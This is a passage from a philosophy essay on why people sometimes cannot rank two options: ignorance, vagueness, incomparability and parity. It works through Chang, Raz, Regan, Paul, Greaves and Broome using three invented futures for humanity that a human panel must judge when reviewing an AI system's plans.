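# Kinds of preference indeterminacy: ignorance, vagueness, incomparability and parity

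## What it means for neither of two futures to be better

A person's preference between two options is indeterminate when they compare the options and cannot rank them. Neither option seems better, yet the person would not call them equally good. Decision theorists have discussed this since the 1950s, mostly as a difficulty for the axioms of rational preference, and moral philosophers took it up in earnest in the 1980s as a question about value. Everyday examples include choosing between two careers or two holidays. *Value Incommensurability* (Andersson and Herlitz 2022) adds the question of whether Mozart or Michelangelo was the better artist, and the dilemma of Jean-Paul Sartre's student in the Second World War, who could join the French forces in England or stay in France with his mother. Philosophers disagree about the cause. Some think the person lacks information, some that "better"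 is a vague word, some that certain options have no ranking, and some that there is a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. "Hard comparison" is a neutral name for any such pair, whatever the cause.

This section uses three invented futures for humanity as a test case. In Future A, ten billion people live about 120 healthy years each, in societies much like today's. In Future B, one billion people live about a thousand years each and can share memories directly. Future A+ is the same as A, except that everyone gets one more healthy year.

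Suppose also that an AI system draws up one plan that leads to A and another that leads to B. It describes both outcomes in as much detail as people can take in, and a panel then approves, rejects or ranks the plans in a step called human review. The panel members need not understand how each plan works, because the AI handles the means and they judge the outcomes. This arrangement relies on the panel being able to reach a verdict. If the members cannot say that A is better, that B is better, or that the two are equally good, what the AI should do next depends on why they cannot. A fuller description may help if they lack facts, but it will do little if the options have no ranking.

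### Better in what respect

Every comparison is made in some respect. Ruth Chang calls this respect the "covering value" in her *Introduction* (1997) to a collection of essays on the subject, though the more common term now is "covering consideration". For example, cheese is better than chalk as a housewarming gift, even though the two are proverbially impossible to compare. A full statement that one thing is better than another therefore has three places, as in "x is better than y with respect to V".

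Whether the two futures are hard to compare depends on the choice of V. If V is the total number of years lived, A+ comes first with about 1.21 trillion, followed by A with about 1.2 trillion and B with about one trillion. If V is years per person, B comes first by a factor of about eight. The comparison becomes hard only when V is a broad consideration such as goodness as a future for humanity, which includes the number of people, length of life, health, relationships and probably a good deal else. Chang describes a person who cannot tell whether a Hitchcock thriller or a Bach concert would give more pleasure, and who decides by novelty instead. A reviewer might make the same switch, reporting which future holds more years of life because that question has an answer, and the panel's verdict would not show that the reviewer had done so.

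Some considerations do not apply to the things being compared. The number four is neither tastier nor less tasty than the colour blue, because neither has a taste. A and B are different, since both can clearly be good or bad as futures.

The notation x ≽ y means that x is at least as good as y with respect to one covering consideration, which stays fixed throughout. We say x is better than y when x ≽ y holds and y ≽ x does not, and that they are equally good when both hold.

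- Completeness: for every pair x and y, either x ≽ y or y ≽ x.
- Transitivity: if x ≽ y and y ≽ z, then x ≽ z.
- Trichotomy: if x and y are comparable, then one is better than the other or they are equally good.

Length, weight and age satisfy all of these conditions. Completeness and trichotomy are easy to confuse, but a person can accept trichotomy and still deny completeness, by believing that some pairs are not comparable. Chang objects that much of rational choice theory treats trichotomy as part of the meaning of comparison, when it is a claim that needs a defence.

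Completeness is attractive in practice because, together with transitivity, it guarantees that any finite list of acts contains one that ranks at least as high as all the others. Savage (1972) made the two conditions his first postulate in *Foundations of Statistics*, originally published in 1954, and derived this result from it. A panel whose rankings met the postulate could always name a top plan.

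### Gaps in preference and gaps in value

Savage's postulate concerns what a person prefers. Decision theorists usually read x ≽ y as "this person prefers x to y or is indifferent between them". On that reading, a person has a gap in her preferences when she prefers neither A nor B and is not indifferent between them. A gap in value is a fact about the options rather than the person, and it exists when neither option is better and they are not equally good.

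What people prefer can differ from what is better. A tired reviewer may have no preference between A and A+, although A+ is better. Another may firmly prefer B because she would like to live a thousand years, even if neither future is better for humanity. So a panel's indecision is at most evidence that neither future is better, and its confidence doesn't prove that one is.

Thomas Raleigh notes in *The Argument From Small Improvement is a Red Herring* that "preference" can mean the choice a person makes, the choice she would make, or a state of mind that causes her choices. Economists mostly mean the choice she makes, so a gap in her preferences is hard to observe, because she will pick something if she has to. Savage distrusted introspection and wanted to infer preferences from decisions. He considered treating some pairs of acts as incomparable to express feelings of indecision, but guessed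 that this would be a "blind alley".

Some philosophers link preference and value by definition. On one such account, x is better than y exactly when reason requires a person to prefer x to y. So if neither is better, reason does not require a person to prefer either one. Individual reviewers can still have preferences that reason does not require, or lack ones that it does.

Most writers discuss this under the word "incommensurable", but they disagree about its meaning, so two authors who both call A and B incommensurable may have no belief in common about them. The philosophers of science Thomas Kuhn and Paul Feyerabend used it for claims that nobody can translate from one scientific framework into another, a sense that Chang sets aside as irrelevant to choice. She reserves the word for things that share no scale of units. The classic case is the side and diagonal of a square, whose lengths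 do not form a ratio of whole numbers. Such options can still have a clear order, and Chang's example is that one act can be morally better than another without being better by 2.34 units. Joseph Raz, a philosopher of law and politics, applied the word to pairs in which neither option is better and the two are not equal, and he treated "incomparable" as a synonym. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* uses Raz's condition but treats incomparability as only one way of meeting it, while Andersson and Herlitz use "incommensurable" for every kind of hard comparison. James Griffin even extended it to cases where any amount of one good outweighs any amount of another, which is a definite ranking.

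### The small improvement argument

The best-known reason not to call A and B equally good is the small improvement argument. If they were equally good, the panel could toss a coin to choose between them. Applied to the three futures, the argument runs as follows.

1. A is not better than B, and B is not better than A.
2. A+ is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.
4. Suppose that A and B are equally good.
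5. Then A+ is better than B, since A+ is better than A and A is exactly as good as B.
6. But A+ is not better than B, by line 3. So the supposition is false, and A and B are not equally good.
7. With line 1, it follows that A is neither better than B, nor worse, nor equally good.

The claim that A+ is better than A is about as safe as a value claim can be, because the worlds differ only by an extra healthy year for everyone. The claim that A+ is not better than B is a reviewer's judgement, and an understandable one, because someone who could not decide between ten billion familiar lives and one billion very long ones is unlikely to find that a 121st year settles the matter. If A and B were exactly equally good, the extra year would have to make A+ better than B, as a gram tips a balanced pair of scales.

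The argument needs only an option that is better than A and not better than B, whatever the size of the improvement. A small improvement makes it believable that A+ is not better than B. If everyone in A gained two hundred years instead of one, many reviewers might well say that the improved A is better than B.

Line 5 uses transitivity to infer that A+ is better than B. Since A+ ≽ A and, by the supposition, A ≽ B, transitivity gives A+ ≽ B. If B were also at least as good as A+, then A ≽ B and B ≽ A+ would give A ≽ A+, which contradicts the claim that A+ is better than A. So A+ is strictly better than B. Some versions of the argument appear to manage without transitivity. In one, by Messerli and Reuter, the supposition that x and y are equal licenses swapping x for y in any comparison, as if by ordinary logic. Raleigh replies that the equals sign there means "equally good", not "the very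 same thing", so the right to swap is a substantial assumption, and transitivity across equality follows from it.

His larger point is that the same argument can be used against transitivity instead of completeness. If we keep the first three lines and assume completeness, A and B must be equally good, since neither is better. Then A+ is better than A, and A is as good as B, but A+ is not better than B, so transitivity fails. The three judgements about the futures are therefore inconsistent with the combination of completeness and transitivity, but the small improvement argument by itself gives no reason to drop completeness rather than transitivity, which is why Raleigh calls it a red herring. Messerli and Reuter's experiments even suggest that most people would violate transitivity in such cases.

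The objection is logically correct, and it changes what the argument can claim. It matters less for the study of hard comparisons, because many people have independent reasons to keep transitivity. Raleigh himself leans weakly toward keeping it, and he quotes the game theorist Robert Aumann, who thought completeness was perhaps the most questionable axiom of utility theory, even as an ideal. A minority, including Larry Temkin, would give up transitivity because they think how good a thing is may depend on what it is compared with. The four usual explanations of hard comparisons all keep transitivity.

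The argument began as a point about preference. Savage proposed a test for indifference: if a person regards two acts as equivalent, adding an "arbitrarily small bonus" to one should lead her to choose it. He admitted that the test begs the question to some extent, since the tester must already know what counts as a small bonus. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, R. Duncan Luce published a version of the argument in 1958 and credited it to Howard Raiffa. Raleigh instead credits Ronald de Sousa with the first presentation, in 1974. De Sousa imagined a woman who seems indifferent between her virtue and $1,000. She prefers $1,500 to $1,000, so by the axioms she should prefer $1,500 to her virtue, but she does not. He concluded that the options were incomparable.

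Derek Parfit and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong made the argument for value in the mid-1980s, but most later work starts from Raz's *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). Under Raz's test, which he called the "mark of incommensurability", two options are incommensurable if neither is better than the other and there is, or could be, a further option that is better than one of them but not better than the other. His example was a choice between a career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist, where a slightly better legal career would still not be better than the musical one. In the case of the two futures, A+ is the further option. Because the test says "or could be", A+ only has to be imaginable, and need not be a plan that the AI could carry out.

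### Four explanations

The argument concludes that A is not better than B, that B is not better than A, and that the two are not equally good, but its reasoning refutes only equality. The other two claims are premises. They are supported by reviewers having compared both futures and found neither better, but failing to find A better is weaker than finding that A is not better. In *The small improvement argument* (2008), Espinoza objects on similar grounds that the argument cannot be used to distinguish incomparability from indeterminacy caused by the vagueness of words like "better than". According to Raleigh, Donald Regan held that a fully rational person would never be justified in making all the judgements in the premises, and should conclude only that she is uncertain which relation holds.

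If the explanation is ignorance, one of the three ordinary relations does hold between A and B, but the reviewers do not know which. They have either mistaken "we cannot see which is better" for "neither is better" or misjudged A+ against B.

If the indeterminacy is due to vagueness, then "better as a future for humanity" has borderline cases, and the comparison of A and B is one of them, so it may be neither true nor false that A is better. Philosophers call each admissible way of making the phrase precise a sharpening. Choosing a sharpening would produce a ranking of A and B, though a different sharpening might reverse it.

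Two futures, A and B, are incomparable when A is not better than B, not worse and not equally good, and no other positive relation of value holds between them. More facts about B or a stricter definition would not change this.

Finally, Chang proposes that A and B are comparable through a fourth relation, parity, which she calls being "on a par". She accepts that A is neither better than, worse than, nor equal to B, but rejects trichotomy, the assumption that comparable items must stand in one of those three relations. She supports comparability with a chaining argument, which links two very different items through a series of small changes.

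Ignorance can often be ruled out early when the options are familiar. Andersson and Herlitz rule it out for their own examples, arguing that neither study nor expert advice would tell anyone whether music is a higher art than sculpture. That is persuasive because people already know a great deal about both. Ignorance is harder to rule out for unfamiliar futures, because nobody has lived for a thousand years or remembered a stranger's childhood from the inside. Reviewers do not know whether people in B would grow bored or whether friendships would last for centuries, and both affect how good B would be.

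Some familiar words are also hard to apply to B, because people learned to talk about a life, a person or a private thought in a world where memories were separate and everyone died within about a century. If two people in B remember the same childhood, it is unclear whether they have two lives in the sense that two people in A do, and even a complete description of what happens in their heads might not settle the question. The two futures also offer different kinds of goods. A has more people and continuity with the societies we know, while B has longer lives and a form of closeness that nobody has experienced. Someone who believes in many separate values will suspect that there is no rate of exchange between some of these goods. But the same person would easily rank B above a future in which a billion people live in constant pain, so B can be compared with at least some futures. This is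 one starting point for defenders of parity.

These explanations also don't exclude one another. Reviewers could lack facts about B, learn them, and then find that the remaining difficulty lies in the word "better" or in the options themselves. At every stage, they might tell the AI that they cannot say which future is better.

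## Ignorance: a ranking exists but reviewers cannot see it

If ignorance keeps the reviewers from ranking A and B, they may lack facts about what would happen in each future. They may know the facts but not what living in either future would be like. Or they may know all of this and still be unsure what matters in a future and how much.

Missing facts are the easiest to supply. The description of B, for example, does not mention children. If the population stays at one billion and everyone lives a thousand years, there are only about a million births a year, compared with about 83 million in A. A reviewer who was torn between the two might prefer A as soon as she learned this, because she thinks a world with so few children has lost something important. Her comparison was hard only because the description left this fact out. Other facts are harder to get, such as whether leaders who live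 for centuries would ever give up power. An AI system can still estimate the chances, and the panel can ask how accurate its earlier estimates were.

### What living there would be like

L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that sometimes no description can tell people what they need to know to make a choice. An experience is "epistemically transformative" if it teaches a person something she could not have learned without having it. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of durian, a fruit. Someone who has heard that it smells like dead rats still does not know what it tastes like or whether she would like it. An experience is "personally transformative" if it changes what a person cares about. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, falling in love can be both, and so can having a first child, which is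 Paul's main example.

The reconstruction in *Transformative Experiences and the Equivocation Objection* begins with two premises, and the rest follows once we add what decision theory requires.

1. You can know what an experience is like only if you have had it.
2. You can estimate the value of what it is like only if you know what it is like.
3. So before you have the experience, you cannot estimate its value.
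4. According to standard decision theory, you should choose the option with the highest expected value, and to calculate that you need a value for every possible outcome.
5. So you cannot use decision theory to choose whether to have the experience.

Paul concludes in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting* that people do not choose rationally when they decide whether to have a child based on what they think it would be like for them. The problem differs from ordinary risk, in which a gambler knows roughly what winning a hundred pounds would be worth to her but not whether she will win. A prospective parent could be certain that the child will arrive and still have no value to assign to the experience.

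Future B, with its thousand-year lives and shared memories, looks like a case of this kind.

The obvious reply is to ask people who have had the experience. Harman (2015), in *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, argues that we can reasonably rely on what other people tell us about the value of their lives. The statistician Andrew Gelman argues similarly in *My thoughts on L. A. Paul’s “Transformative Experience”* (2025) that people resemble one another in many ways, so someone deciding about parenthood can extrapolate from older people like herself who faced the same decision. Paul (2019) answers with the case of a man blind from birth who is considering an operation to gain sight. She can tell him that green will be his favourite colour, but this doesn't teach him what seeing green is like. However, she accepts that testimony about which option will make us happier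 can help us pick the one likely to maximise happiness.

That concession helps reviewers. They are not choosing lives for themselves, and the covering consideration is goodness as a future for humanity, so they need to know how good the lives in B are but don't need to be able to imagine them. Line 2 of the argument also looks too strong as a general claim. Most people who have never passed a kidney stone know it would be bad because enough people have told them so.

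Nobody has lived in B. Reviewers can consult people who come close in one respect, such as identical twins, couples married for seventy years or people who have reached 110, but going from 110 years to a thousand means extrapolating far beyond anything on record. Volunteers in a trial could share memories for five years and report on the experience, and the panel could question them as Harman suggests we question anyone whose judgement about her own life may be distorted. Her example is someone who moves from being glad that something happened to thinking it was for the best. But no trial can produce a report on the nine-hundredth year of a life until someone has lived that long. An AI system could predict what people in B would say about their lives, but the panel would have no actual reports to check the predictions against.

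### Whose values to use

Even if the panel somehow received honest reports from B, it would still have to decide how much weight to give them, because life in B may have changed what people there want. *Précis of “Transformative Experience”* (Paul 2019) opens with a story in which Dracula offers a person a single chance to become a vampire. Dracula's minions all think the choice is easy. Their enthusiasm gives little guidance to someone who is still human, because the bite may have given the minions a taste for vampire life.

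The philosopher Richard Pettigrew takes up this problem in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019). A person whose values will change has to choose now, and her present and future selves may disagree about the options. Pettigrew proposes that she use a weighted average of what her past, present and future selves value. To apply this to the two futures with invented numbers, suppose the reviewers, by their present values, rate A at 50 and B at 40, while the people of B would rate A at 20 and B at 90. If the values of B's people get a weight of one eighth, both futures average 46.25. A larger weight favors B, and a smaller one favors A.

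So the answer depends on the weight, and it's difficult to see what would determine it. A person has some reason to care about all of her selves, because they are all her. But the panel is choosing for other people, and which people exist depends on the choice. Perhaps the people of A would rate A at 90 and B at 10, because they would find shared memories a horrible invasion. Then each future is better by the values of the people who would live in it. The panel could know all these ratings and still not know which ones to use.

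### Whether an answer always exists

Suppose a reviewer knows what would happen in both futures and what life is like in each, but is still torn. She might not know how much the number of lives matters compared with their length, or how much closeness matters compared with continuity. This is ignorance only if there is a truth about their relative importance.

In an essay in the 1997 collection that Chang introduced, the legal philosopher Donald Regan argues that for any two items, either one is better or they are equally good. When a comparison is hard, we have failed to find out which. He objects to the first step of the small improvement argument, where the reviewer judges that neither A nor B is better than the other. He argues that the judgements in the argument seem reasonable only when the options are very different, and those are the options people find hard to compare correctly.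 The reviewer is therefore not justified in making the first judgement, and without it the argument cannot show that A is neither better than, worse than, nor equal to B.

Part of the attraction of this view, as Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, points out, is that value comparisons then work in the same way as comparisons of length. One stick is longer than another, or shorter, or the same length, whether or not anyone has measured them. The price is a commitment that many people find hard to believe. If a ranking always exists, then as we add people to A one at a time, there is an exact number at which A stops being worse than B, and one additional person makes the difference. (Epistemicists hold a related view about vague words, namely that they have exact boundaries which we cannot know.)

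The main objection is that in some hard comparisons there is nothing to be ignorant of. Chang asks us to imagine tasting a cup of coffee and a cup of tea, and judging that neither tastes better to us. A slightly more fragrant cup of the tea would taste better than the first cup, but not better than the coffee. If either the coffee or the original tea does taste better to us, that is a fact about our own taste that we can't discover even in the most favourable conditions, having just tasted both. Chang's *Are Hard Choices Cases of Incomparability?* makes the same point with rocky road ice cream and mango sorbet. Jeff McMahan suggested to her that memory might be the problem, because the taste of the coffee has begun to fade by the time the tea arrives. She replies that we could instead compare two dresses hanging side by side in plain view.

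A defender of Regan could concede the cases of drinks and dresses but keep the view for more important comparisons, since nobody has this kind of authority about which career is better or which society is more just. Chang's second example addresses such cases. An appointments committee must decide which of two philosophers, Aye and Bea, has shown more talent in her work so far. The members read everything, argue about it, consult people around the world, and conclude that neither has shown more talent. According to Chang, they have positive evidence that neither is better and are not uncertain. If Regan is right, their conclusion is wrong, and he must also say that people make this mistake systematically and explain why.

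Regan could explain this by saying that people confuse "we have no way to tell" with "there is nothing to tell". Chang thinks this misdescribes the committee, whose members believe they have found something out. It is less clear that they have. If judges can detect only fairly large differences in talent, careful reading will not produce a winner when the difference is small, and a slight improvement in Aye's record will not change the result. The judges would then feel they had discovered that neither candidate is better. So the committee example does not refute Regan, although the drinks example comes close. Chang's other argument is harder to answer. If the concept of comparison required one of the three relations to hold, it would be strange for so many competent people to miss this. If the claim is true in some weaker way, it could have exceptions, and her examples are good candidates.

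Regan's explanation is much stronger for A and B, however, because the panel has nothing like the evidence about B that the drinker and the committee have about their options. Anyone using the two futures as a counterexample to Regan would first have to remove the panel's ignorance about facts and experience.

### Choosing without knowing which is better

Suppose Regan is right and each of the three futures has an exact value on a scale from 0 to 100. The reviewer knows that A is worth 50 and A+ is worth 51, but all she knows about B is that its value is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. Pettigrew answers Paul in much the same way in an earlier paper, *Transformative experience and decision theory*, by reformulating decision theory so that a person who doesn't know how much she would value an outcome can assign probabilities to the possible values.

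The reviewer can't say whether A+ is better than B. She thinks there is a 51 percent chance that it is, so if she said yes, she would have a 49 percent chance of being wrong. She gives A a 50 percent chance of being better than B. The extra healthy year in A+ raises her confidence by only one percentage point, so she reports that it does not settle the matter.

Her answers therefore look just like the premises of the small improvement argument, although every future in the example has an exact value. But the chance that B is worth exactly 50 is zero, so she can be certain that the first premise is false without knowing whether A or B is better. This is a numerical example of Regan's diagnosis.

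She should still choose A+, because it is worth 51 for certain and B has an expected value of 50. An option's expected value is the average of its possible values, weighted by their probabilities. In the terms of Greaves's *Cluelessness*, she does not know which option is "objectively" better, meaning which has the better consequences. Because her probabilities are precise, she does know which is "subjectively" better, meaning which has the higher expected value given those probabilities.

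But the margin is only one point. If she could learn B's value before choosing, she would take B whenever it was worth more than 51 and A+ otherwise, which would give her a future worth about 63 on average. Learning B's value is worth up to 12 points, twelve times as much as the extra year. So if more research on B is possible and not too costly, the panel should ask for it before approving either plan.

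This calculation assumes that the outcomes all have values on a single scale, which would be false if some of them were incomparable, and that a gamble is as good as its expected value. It also takes the reviewer's probabilities at face value, but a planner that searches thousands of futures will tend to find the ones she overrates.

### When no single probability is right

The reviewer gave every value of B an equal chance because she had no evidence favouring one over another. She was applying the principle of indifference, the principle that we should give equal probability to possibilities when we have no more reason to believe one than another. As Greaves explains, the problem is that there is usually more than one way to divide up the possibilities. If all we know is that someone will take a book from a shelf, we could give "red" and "not red" a probability of one half each, or give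 every colour an equal probability, and the probability of red would differ.

The same thing happens with B. Suppose the reviewer thinks about how close people in B would become, on a scale from 0 to 10, and believes that B's value is the square of that number. If she spreads her probability evenly over the scale, B's expected value is about 33. Suppose instead that she thinks about how badly things could go wrong, also from 0 to 10, and believes that B's value is 100 minus the square of that number. Spreading her probability evenly over this scale gives an expected value of about 67. B's value ranges from 0 to 100 in both cases, and she is equally ignorant in both, but A+ has a higher expected value than B in the first case and a lower one in the second.

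She might reject the most extreme of these approaches and still be left with a range. If the probabilities she can't rule out give B an expected value anywhere from 40 to 60, then A+, at 51, beats B on some of them and loses on others. An improved A would have to be worth more than 60 to win on all of them. The small improvement now settles neither her choice nor her judgement, although there is still an exact fact about which future is better.

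Philosophers call this state imprecise credence. Greaves describes it with a set of probability functions instead of one. The idea is that a rational person keeps all the functions when the evidence does not favour one over the others. She then needs a rule for choosing when the functions disagree. Greaves compares three rules, which give these results for the choice between A, A+ and B.

- On the liberal rule, an act is permissible unless some other act has a higher expected value on every function. A is ruled out, because A+ always beats it. A+ and B are both permissible.
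- On the restrictive rule, an act is permissible only if no other act has a higher expected value on any function. Nothing passes. The panel would do wrong whatever it chose.
- On the supervaluational rule, whether an act is permissible has a definite answer only where all the functions agree. A is definitely not permissible, and for A+ and B there is no definite answer. (One clause in Greaves's preprint has "all" where this idea seems to need "any". Read literally, it would make both of them definitely permissible, as on the liberal rule.)

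A more cautious panel might compare the worst cases and choose A+, whose lowest expected value is 51, over B, whose lowest is 40. Paul and the sociologist Kieran Healy discuss a play-it-safe rule of this type in Crooked Timber's *What you can’t expect when you’re expecting* (2013). If the worst case of having a child is worse than the worst case of not having one, everyone who follows the rule will remain childless, including a woman who believes she would love to have a baby. The panel would have a similar complaint about its own rule, which would still favour A+ if B's range ran from 50 to 90.

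### Cluelessness about the long run

Greaves turned to imprecise credence because of a puzzle about the remote effects of what we do. If you stop to help an old lady across the road, you slightly delay her and everyone else you meet afterwards, and some of those people will conceive a child that day. A delay of seconds changes which child they have, so that child's life and its effects on later generations are partly consequences of your stopping. These effects are unlikely to cancel out. If an act has 10,000 independent effects of one unit each, and each is as likely to be good as bad, the total will on average be about 80 units away from zero. The benefit to the old lady is tiny by comparison, so we can hardly ever be confident that an act has the better consequences overall.

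Greaves argues that this sort of cluelessness, which she calls simple, is no obstacle to choosing. For every story in which helping the old lady leads to a murderous dictator in the next century, there is an equally plausible story in which not helping her does. We should give the two stories equal probability, so they cancel out in the expected values. This uses the principle of indifference again, which the philosopher James Lenman rejects because of the problem with dividing up possibilities. Greaves replies that only the unrestricted version fails. She points out that the standard statistical reasoning behind medical trials also relies on a form of the principle, since it starts from a "flat" prior, which favours no possibility before the data come in. Anyone who rejected the principle altogether would have no grounds for following a doctor's advice about which treatments are likely to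 help. Her reply is convincing in the old lady's case, because the two stories are symmetrical.

Complex cluelessness is worse because we have reasons to think that the unforeseen effects of one act will tend to be better, different reasons to think the opposite, and no clear way to weigh them. Greaves's example is a charity that distributes bednets against malaria. Charity evaluators count the young children whose lives the nets save. But saving those lives also changes the size of the population for decades, and there are serious arguments both that this is good and that it is bad. The population effects could be larger than the benefit to the children. The arguments on the two sides are not symmetrical, so nothing justifies giving each side a probability of exactly one half.

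The long-run effects of A and B are like this. People who expect to be alive in eight hundred years have a strong personal reason to look after the planet, which favours B. But a world with a million births a year might become rigid, with the same people and opinions in charge for centuries, which favours A. An AI system could develop both arguments in great detail, and the panel might be no closer to knowing how to weigh them.

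Greaves takes seriously the sceptical reply that there is nothing special about cluelessness. On the orthodox Bayesian view, a rational person has a precise probability for everything, so the reviewer should settle on one, by whatever means, and choose by expected value. Greaves says this may be correct, though she suspects that something deeper is going on. The view's main advantage is that it always gives an answer, but that answer can be arbitrary. If one reviewer settles on 49 for B and another on 53, with the same evidence, the first approves A+ and the second approves B, and neither can give the other a reason to change their estimate.

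If the panel keeps the whole range instead, it knows what evidence would settle the choice. Research that brought the top of the range below 51 would be enough to choose A+, and research that brought the bottom above 51 would be enough to choose B. But research might not narrow the range when the uncertainty comes from competing arguments, because further study may turn up new arguments on both sides.

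## Vagueness: value words with no settled boundary

Reviewers might know everything about A and B and still be unable to rank them, because "better as a future for humanity" has no exact meaning. Baldness is the usual example. Suppose Herbert has thinning hair, and we know how many hairs he has, how thick they are and where they grow. We may still hesitate to call him either bald or not bald. He is a borderline case, one where a word neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply.

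Vague words also lead to the sorites paradox. Losing one hair never seems to turn a man who isn't bald into a bald one. But if it never does, a man with a full head of hair could lose it all, one hair at a time, without going bald. Constantinescu (2011), in *Value Incomparability and Indeterminacy*, constructs the same paradox for a comparison between David Lodge and Thomas Talentless, an invented novelist who is clearly worse. If we repeatedly make Talentless slightly more insightful, he eventually becomes clearly better than Lodge, yet no single step seems large enough to make the difference.

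Value words are often vague because they depend on other vague words. Elson, in *Incommensurability as Vagueness*, imagines three people who each give £5 a month to charity. King is clearly rich, and giving so little makes him stingy. Pauper is clearly not rich and not stingy. Merchant is borderline rich. If only her wealth bears on whether £5 is a stingy gift, she must also be borderline stingy.

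Value words also combine several considerations, and ordinary usage doesn't determine how to weigh them against each other. Even "bald" works like this. Hank has fewer hairs than Henry, but they cover his whole head, while Henry's thicker hairs grow in a ring around the sides. To decide who is balder, we would have to know how much coverage makes up for having fewer hairs, and nobody has needed to settle that.

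### Making a vague word precise

One sharpening of "bald" applies to everyone with fewer than 1,000 hairs, and another to everyone with fewer than 1,001. A sharpening is admissible only if it gets the clear cases right, so no admissible sharpening of "bald" applies to a man with a full head of hair. According to supervaluation, a theory Kit Fine developed in 1975, a sentence is definitely true if it is true on every admissible sharpening and definitely false if it is false on every one. If it is true on some and false on others, it is neither definitely true nor definitely false.

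To apply this to the three futures, suppose the panel's covering consideration is flourishing, and that only healthy life and closeness between people count towards it. A future gets one point for every ten billion years of healthy life, which gives 120 to A, 121 to A+ and 100 to B. For closeness, A and A+ get 10 points each and B gets 30. To find a future's total, we multiply its closeness points by a weight and add its life points. The ordinary meaning of "flourishing" restricts the weight only to the range from 0.5 to 1.5, and each weight in that range is a sharpening. The table gives the totals on four sharpenings.

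| Weight on closeness | A | A+ | B | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 125 | 126 | 115 | A+, then A, then B |
| 1 | 130 | 131 | 130 | A+, then A and B equal |
| 1.02 | 130.2 | 131.2 | 130.6 | A+, then B, then A |
| 1.5 | 135 | 136 | 145 | B, then A+, then A |

A+ beats A at every weight, so it is definitely true that A+ is better than A. But A+ is ahead of B in the first three rows and behind in the last, so it is neither definitely true nor definitely false that A+ is better than B. The extra year changes the comparison with B only for weights from 1 up to 1.05, where A+ beats B and A does not. So a reviewer who feels that the extra year doesn't settle the comparison is right on nearly all the sharpenings.

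One premise of the small improvement argument is that A+ is not better than B. On this theory, that premise is not definitely true, because it is false in three of the four rows. The reviewer can correctly say only that A+ is not *definitely* better than B. This weaker claim is compatible with one of the three ordinary relations holding on every sharpening, as in the table. The example illustrates the complaint in *The small improvement argument* that the argument does not separate incomparability from vagueness.

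Under supervaluation, the sentence "B is better than A, or worse, or equally good" is definitely true because it is true on every way of making "better" precise, yet none of its three parts is definitely true. Critics object that an "or" sentence can be true only if at least one of its parts is true. A defender can point to a patch of colour between red and orange, which many people would agree is red or orange while refusing to say which.

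Some comparisons stay easy even when the weight is vague. If B had 60 points for closeness instead of 30, it would beat A for any weight above 0.4, and therefore on every admissible sharpening. Elson uses a similar model to explain why options with different strengths are often easy to rank and rarely exactly equal. In the table, A and B are equal only when the weight is exactly 1, but to be definitely equal they would have to be equal on every admissible sharpening.

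### Old words in new worlds

Herbert is a borderline case in a familiar world, but other borderline cases appear only when the world changes. In 1945 the philosopher Friedrich Waismann called this the "open texture" of words. He asked what we would say about a creature that seemed to be a cat but later grew to a gigantic size, or came back to life after dying. The meaning of "cat" does not settle the matter, because people learned the word from ordinary cats without having to decide such cases. Waismann distinguished open texture from vagueness because we can reduce a word's vagueness by adding rules for known cases, but we can't write rules for every case that might turn up. He thought of open texture as the possibility of vagueness, since a word with no borderline cases now may have many later.

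In future B, that possibility would become a fact for several words that matter to the panel. For example, we normally count persons by counting living human bodies, which works because each body has its own memories. Suppose people in B live in groups of five and share nearly all their memories within the group. Each of the five remembers the same wedding from the inside and feels the same guilt about the same lie. But they still have five bodies and can disagree about dinner. We could count five persons or one, and either count would continue part of our existing practice.

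How we count persons can decide the ranking. If each group is one person, and we count years of life per person instead of per body, B has 200 million persons and its life points fall from 100 to 20. B would then need a weight on closeness above 5 to catch up with A, far outside the admissible range. So on this sharpening of "person", A is better than B for every admissible weight. If each body is a person, the ranking still depends on the weight.

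Elson gives a simpler case in which a vague category makes a comparison vague. Suppose a country's military strength depends only on how many men of military age it has, and that men of 57 are a borderline case. One country has 20,000 more men of 57 than its neighbour, and the neighbour has 10,000 more men of 50. It is then unclear which country is stronger, although only one consideration matters.

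Privacy raises a similar difficulty. A person in B who lets a friend into her memories resembles someone who hands over her diary, which is compatible with having a private life. But she also resembles someone whose house has no doors, since her friend will find things she had forgotten and never chose to show. The friend also comes away with her memories of other people, who may not have agreed to this. Zeller (2025), in *Against metaphysics by fiat*, argues that all borderline cases are cases of "competing similarity", in which a thing resembles both the clear examples of a word and the clear examples of its opposite, and each resemblance is a reason to classify it accordingly.

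Friends today get to know each other slowly, by choosing what to tell, and they trust each other about the rest. In B, two strangers could know each other completely within an afternoon. B is full of friendship if friendship is mostly mutual knowledge, but has very little if it is mostly trust in the absence of full knowledge. The ordinary idea of friendship has always included both, and until now they have usually occurred together.

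### Soft and hard incommensurateness

John Broome, the best-known defender of the view that hard comparisons are cases of vagueness, calls two things "incommensurate" when neither is definitely better than the other and they are not definitely equally good. In *soft* incommensurateness, it is unclear whether one is better, the other is better, or they are equally good, as with A and B in the table. In *hard* incommensurateness, it is definitely false that either is better and definitely false that they are equally good. Broome thinks that all hard comparisons of value involve soft incommensurateness. Joseph Raz's view and Chang's alternative, parity, both involve the hard kind.

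The difference appears if we hold A fixed and vary the length of life in B. On the scoring above, B beats A for every admissible weight if its people live longer than 1,100 years, and loses for every admissible weight if they live less than 900. Between 900 and 1,100 the result depends on the weight, so the versions of B in that range are softly incommensurate with A. A defender of hard incommensurateness would add a zone in the middle, perhaps from 950 to 1,050 years, where it is false that B is better, worse or equally good. In the rest of the range, the comparison might still be vague.

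The same structure can arise with words that have nothing to do with value. Broome compares a reddish orange with a series of colours running from pure red to bluish purple. The pure red is definitely redder than the orange and the bluish purple is definitely not, but it is hard to say for many of the purplish reds in between. Few people would think this requires a special relation between colours.

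### The collapsing principle

Broome's original argument, published in 1997, was that vagueness and hard incommensurateness cannot exist together. It depends on what he called the collapsing principle:

If it is false that y is more F than x, and not false that x is more F than y, then it is true that x is more F than y.

Here F can be any property that comes in degrees, such as "red", "tall" or "good". The principle is attractive because of an asymmetry between x and y. If it is false that y is more F than x, but not false that x is more F than y, then the case for x being more F seems stronger, and that looks like enough to make x more F.

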